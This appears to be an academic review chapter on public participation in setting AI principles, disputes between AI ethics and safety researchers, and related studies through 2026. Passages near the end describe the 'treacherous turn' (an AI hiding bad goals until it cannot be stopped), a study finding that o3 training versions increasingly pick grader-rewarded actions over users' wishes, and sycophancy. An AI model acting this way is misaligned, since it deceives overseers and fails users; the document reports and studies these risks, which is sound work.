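Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public to propose principles. The two organisations used Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles, the "constitution", and train a language model to prefer answers that fit it. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. On the online platform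 Polis, participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries.

Software then sorted the participants by their votes into two opinion groups, A and B, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers ranked each statement s by its "group-aware consensus":

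GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s).

They kept statements that scored above about 0.72. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but the formula is stricter. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement, nearly four-fifths of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.475 and fails. To pass, a statement needs at least 72% agreement in both groups. This protects a minority large enough to form one of the groups, but a small minority scattered across both can still lose every vote.

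About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. They gave both models a standard test of social bias, which asks questions without enough information to answer them and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, and the difference was comparatively large for disability.

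The two models did equally well in mathematics and general knowledge, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored slightly higher on harmlessness, by 22 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

The model's values were chosen through a public process, and it showed a measured reduction in bias, a combination Gabriel and Ghazavi might have hoped for. But the reduction is not evidence of legitimacy, because the model would have had the same scores if Anthropic's staff had written the same principles without giving anyone outside the company a say.

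More surprisingly, in a test based on opinion surveys, the public's model matched Americans' political views slightly less well than the other model did, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to take sides. The public's principles led the model away from copying the public's opinions. A machine trained directly on people's answers, as some researchers proposed to do with the Moral Machine data, could not have distinguished those principles from those opinions.

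The process has a claim to legitimacy because a representative sample proposed the content and mostly agreed on it. But the researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, wrote 21 statements to start the voting, and set the cut-off so that the public's list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's. Participants voted on one another's statements but did not debate them, which falls short of the discussion that the 2021 chapter requires. Participants also never said what should happen when two principles conflict. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its constitution.

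### Fair treatment of claims

In 2022 Gabriel argued that AI used in a society's basic institutions must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long Google DeepMind report that Gabriel led, described alignment as a relation between four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. On this view, a system is misaligned if it unduly favours one of them at another's expense. An assistant favours its user over society if it helps the user harass a neighbour, its developer over the user if it flatters people to keep them subscribing, and society over the user if it needlessly restricts the user's freedom for a collective goal.

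The 2021 chapter had mainly contrasted the single user with everyone else. Adding the developer is an improvement, because the company that trains a system has its own interests. But "unduly" needs a standard, which Gabriel and Keeling (2025) try to supply in *A Matter of Principle?*. They reject two popular targets for alignment, human intentions and the formula "helpful, honest and harmless". Both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and neither adequately addresses the need to justify the system's conduct to them. Suppose a hospital's assistant must move someone's appointment to make room for an emergency. Every choice helps one patient and harms another, so an instruction to be helpful and harmless does not settle whom to move. Gabriel explained in a January 2025 talk that the right target is whatever principles a fair process produces, and that these can differ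 between settings.

This works only if such a process exists. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three existing methods: crowdsourcing, Constitutional AI, and reinforcement learning from people's ratings. They argue that where people reasonably disagree, none of these methods gives enough reason to think a controversial answer is correct, or makes it politically legitimate. For example, most raters may be wrong about assisted dying, and the people they outvote never agreed to accept the result.

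Gabriel and Keeling could accept this as a criticism of present methods and ask for better ones. They would have more difficulty with a question on which no fair process would produce agreement. A chatbot can decline to answer such a question, as the public's model often did on politics, but the hospital's assistant cannot avoid it this way, because leaving every appointment where it is also harms someone.

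Razeghi's *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) raises a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on the principles. It draws on research by Maarten Buyl and colleagues into training data in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. In many cases the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer, so the labeller has to decide. Labellers also disagreed in some cases where all the principles favoured the same answer. A company can therefore publish admirable principles while its labellers make many of the decisions, a practice that Buyl and colleagues call "alignment-washing".

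The same gap appeared in the reoffending example, where everyone could endorse fairness and still disagree about the tool. It also appeared in Collective Constitutional AI, which left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. This gap is no reason to give up on principles, since laws need interpretation too. Razeghi recommends recording why one principle overrode another, much as a judge writes an opinion, so that outsiders can review the decision. Such reviews would have to look at what models write in use, because a test that compares two ready-made answers cannot show how often a model would have refused or asked the user what they meant.

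### Who writes the principles in 2026

Companies still write the principles for their own models. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's current constitution, names two of the company's employees as lead authors and also credits other staff, outside reviewers and several Claude models. Anthropic calls it "the final authority on our vision for Claude" and uses it in training. The company wrote it mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility. The legal scholar Yuval Shany objects, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, that Anthropic should therefore also have produced a version for the public.

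In March 2026, Anthropic also published a study in which nearly 81,000 of its users described their hopes and fears about AI. Its *Societal Impacts* page says the company uses its research findings to change Claude's behaviour. This gives users some influence, but the study did not ask them to choose between principles.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose changes and a broad group of staff approves them, with public feedback as one input. The Model Spec handles pluralism by setting a few hard rules and a larger number of defaults, such as tone, that users and developers can change. People who disagree about the defaults can each have the chatbot they prefer, so they don't need to reach consensus on choices that affect only the person making them.

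OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a test of a more organised form of consultation, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of an AI model that OpenAI had told to apply its Model Spec. Most of the disagreement concerned politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it looks, because participants did not have to read the document, and the model that applied it had already learned from data about human preferences.

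OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, and postponed or rejected others after internal review. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the Model Spec's order of authority, so the public has the least influence over the rules that users cannot change.

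## The dispute over present and future harms, 2021 to 2026

Gabriel and Ghazavi hoped for "mutual learning" between fairness research and safety research. Two years later, prominent people in the two fields were arguing publicly about the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Elon Musk and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed early, and the institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures.

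The signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also called for new regulators, outside audits, liability for harm, and watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real. The works they cited as evidence that AI could pose profound risks included *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper critical of large language models. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings likely words together without understanding them.

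### The letter and the reply

The paper's four listed authors did not welcome the citation, and on 31 March 2023 they replied through DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They listed three existing harms that they believed the letter did not address: companies exploited workers and took data on a massive scale, synthetic media spread oppressive ideas and damaged public information, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people.

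This list is a little unfair to the letter. Its signatories did worry about machines flooding the public with propaganda, but they wrote nothing about data workers or discrimination.

Gebru and colleagues also objected to describing AI as a mind. They argued that such language encourages people to trust a chatbot's output and shifts responsibility from companies to their products. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold them responsible for what their products do.

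Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction point out that money, talent and public attention are limited. They argue that existing systems are certainly doing harm, much of it to people with little power, whereas extinction is a conjecture about machines that do not exist. In their view, time spent on the conjecture is taken from people who need help now. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Critics add that the conjecture suits AI companies because it makes their products seem powerful and draws scrutiny away from their present conduct.

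Häggström (2024), a mathematician who works mostly on safety, makes the case for concern about future harms in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He argues that evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, so it would be surprising if greater intelligence were impossible. A machine much better than people at the skills needed to take control may arrive fairly soon, and unless developers make sure that its goals match human values, it may pursue something else at our expense. None of this is certain, but Häggström thinks it reckless to treat uncertainty as a reason to assume that such machines are decades away.

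Waiting for proof would be especially dangerous because of what Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". A capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it, so the first clear proof of danger might come too late. The argument is hard to refute because good behaviour would be no evidence of safety, but researchers can look for lesser warning signs in existing systems.

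Someone could accept both cases, since present harms can be certain while extinction remains possible. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that people should take both kinds of risk seriously. In October 2023 the institute joined Encode Justice in a letter proposing American laws against current and future harms. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher cited in the pause letter, had argued that existing AI could worsen existential threats by influencing decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She objected to how the signatories had used her work, and said that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks".

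The two sides also agreed on a point central to the 2021 chapter, that society must not leave decisions about advanced AI to "unelected tech leaders", as the signatories put it. Gebru and colleagues did not want to leave these decisions to academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley either. They wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants at automated borders, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. This is close to social value alignment, though neither side used the term.

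### Whether talk of extinction distracts

The dispute over priorities depends heavily on whether attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other. Häggström points out that it may or may not. Suppose funders spend $100 million a year on the social effects of AI, and $60 million of that goes to fairness research. If alarm about extinction cuts fairness research's share to 45% and the total stays the same, it loses $15 million. But if the alarm also raises the total to $150 million, fairness research gets $67.5 million, a gain of $7.5 million.

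Häggström cites a 2023 study by Erich Grunewald, who looked at several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after that spring's warnings about extinction. Most showed a substantial increase. The warnings didn't necessarily cause it, because ChatGPT had recently made AI a popular topic, which could have helped both AI ethics and AI safety.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public in three online experiments in 2024: one with 3,000 Americans, one with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and one with 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only their content would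 differ between groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

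| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
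| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards. The only clear change in the table is a rise. The drop in perceived impact just missed the usual 0.05 threshold and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

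These results count against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people forget about bias or misinformation. They can't rule out a small effect, or one that builds up over years, and by 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of news about extinction. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget or a parliament with a crowded timetable has to leave some out. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether grants, jobs and laws have shifted from present harms to future ones, which was a large part of the original complaint.

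### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in the two fields write papers together. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conference series between 2020 and 2025 and compiled 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics. A language model checked the papers that contained at least one keyword, which left 6,442. Each paper then received a score:

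score = safety keywords ÷ (safety keywords + ethics keywords).

Papers that scored 1 were classed as safety papers, those that scored 0 as ethics papers, and those in between as mixed. Only 9.5% were mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers, and kept the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship links stayed within one camp, compared with about half if authors had chosen partners without regard to camp. They describe these links as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but this is hard to reconcile with their own count of authors. Of the 4,564 authors, 27.0% were pure safety, 22.0% were pure ethics, and 51.0% were mixed.

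Their other figures suggest what happened. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' links were with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' links were with other ethics authors. For every link between the camps, that makes 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics, and

(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%.

This doesn't allow for a third group, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left out the mixed authors' links or assigned each mixed author to a camp. If they left out the links, the 83.1% excludes the half of the researchers most likely to work across the divide. If they assigned the authors to camps, many of those counted as "safety" or "ethics" authors have done some of both.

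The 51.0% figure also needs caution, because a single ethics keyword in one paper is enough to classify an author who otherwise writes only about safety as mixed. Keywords reflect vocabulary as well as subject matter, so a paper about a badly chosen proxy would probably count as ethics if it discussed "bias" and as safety if it discussed "reward hacking", even if the underlying problem was the same.

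Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few AI researchers have very many co-authors, whatever they work on. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under random labels, which is better evidence of a gap.

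People can learn from work without joining its authors, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what each field writes about. They collected 1,770 ethics papers, from the two main conferences on the subject, and 1,780 safety papers, from an earlier review and the websites of laboratories and researchers. A language model converted each title and abstract into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is

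cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The average similarity between the two sets of papers rose over the years. Safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper, and ethics papers did not move towards safety in the same way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of the recent rise may come from researchers using AI to write, which makes everyone's prose more alike.

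They also sorted the papers by the risks and remedies each discussed. Perhaps the most striking overlap was in methods for learning human values and preferences. Safety researchers infer values from behaviour or from people's ratings, while ethics researchers collect the values of different groups and try to encode them. But papers on the risks of failing to understand conflicts between plural values came almost entirely from the ethics side, and safety researchers hardly ever involved members of the public. Safety researchers have thus studied how a machine can learn values much more than whose values it should learn. Gabriel and Ghazavi had argued that no learning method could determine whose values to use, and this was the question they most wanted the fields to work on together.

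The way Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose and sorted papers may exaggerate this gap. They excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer line of work that brings social science into safety research and is an obvious place to look for such studies. They also counted everything at the two ethics conferences as ethics, so Collective Constitutional AI, which Huang and colleagues presented at one of them, counts as ethics even though it involved an AI company. One person sorted all the papers from titles and abstracts alone, and could have missed a discussion of conflicting values inside a technical paper.

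Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways the fields can deal with their differences: attacking each other, refusing to engage, sharing venues while pursuing separate agendas, and "critical bridging", in which researchers state their disagreements openly and work together on shared problems. The 2023 exchange consisted mostly of attacks. The two sets of measurements seem closer to the pattern of shared venues and separate agendas, with some borrowing by safety researchers.

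### Control and politics

Some critics think the word "alignment" is part of the problem. Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025), in *Desired behaviors*, trace its meanings from the technical workings of language models to philosophical debates about extinction, and conclude that it is fundamentally about control. A model learns statistical patterns from human writing, and developers then add values through further training to steer it away from unwanted behaviour. Schwerzmann and Campolo argue that treating ethics as this kind of correction weakens people's ability to make fuller moral judgments and political decisions about how to live with AI.

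For example, a city considering facial recognition for its police could ask the supplier to make error rates equal for all groups. This is a design question, and a good answer would help people the product now misidentifies. But residents may not want the police to scan their faces at all, however accurately.

Gabriel and Ghazavi have a partial answer, because they think design work should follow a public discussion, and the participants could decide that they don't want a system.

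In practice, the organisers decide what is discussed. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the public on how a chatbot should behave, but not on whether to build the next model. The criticism therefore applies better to these consultations than to the chapter. In 2023, both sides raised the question of whether to build more powerful systems. The signatories wanted to stop training them, and Gebru and colleagues rejected the idea that the race to build them was inevitable and that society could only adapt.

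### Harms that fit neither label

By 2026 the labels "near-term" and "long-term" had become harder to apply. In 2024 Häggström had proposed dropping them because the "long-term" danger might be only years away. Researchers could also now test real models for some of the behaviour that Bostrom and Russell had predicted.

One such test concerns reward-seeking. The CoastRunners agent collected points without finishing the race, which can be explained without supposing that it had any concept of reward. A language model can have information about how its developers grade it, and might use this to work out what will score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training encourages this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive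 stages of one reinforcement-learning run and taught each version that its grader would reward one action while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the action that the grader would reward.

A model may do what users want because it is trying to help them or because doing so usually earns a high score. The experiment separates these explanations, which lead to different behaviour only when helping users conflicts with scoring well. It shows that a tendency safety researchers had long worried about can grow during training, in a model much weaker than the ones they feared most. The run did not include safety training, so the result does not show how the version of o3 that OpenAI sold to the public would behave. It also does not show that a model would seize power to get a better score.

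Meanwhile, harms to current users had reached the courts. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They are suing under consumer protection law, accusing OpenAI of unfair and deceptive trade practices for marketing its products as safe (Zweifel-Keegan, *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*). OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

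These harms are present, but they differ from the bias and unequal error rates that fairness researchers mainly studied in 2020. If a chatbot did encourage a user's delusions, one possible cause is sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A model can learn this tendency when developers train it on users' approval. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list sycophancy among the risks that safety researchers study and emotional over-reliance on AI among those that ethics researchers study, but a single conversation could involve both.

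California sued OpenAI in November. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the state's attorney general accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could put the public at risk. The first charge concerns what OpenAI has told its customers, while the second can also cover people who have never used its products. In *AI’s existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) start from AI companies' own warnings about extinction and argue that the public, which funds and fuels the technology, should demand more from them than promises of economic growth. They use the warnings to ask more of companies now, whereas critics in 2023 had feared that such warnings would let companies avoid responsibility.

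Prunkl and Whittlestone's 2020 advice to state which systems and effects one has in mind fits these cases, but people must still choose between remedies. Gebru and colleagues want companies to disclose their training data and model designs so that outsiders can hold them to account. Someone worried about misuse may want the designs of the most capable models kept secret, because the same details could help people who intend harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open how to resolve such conflicts, where the two fields recommend incompatible measures, and expect some to end in political negotiation.
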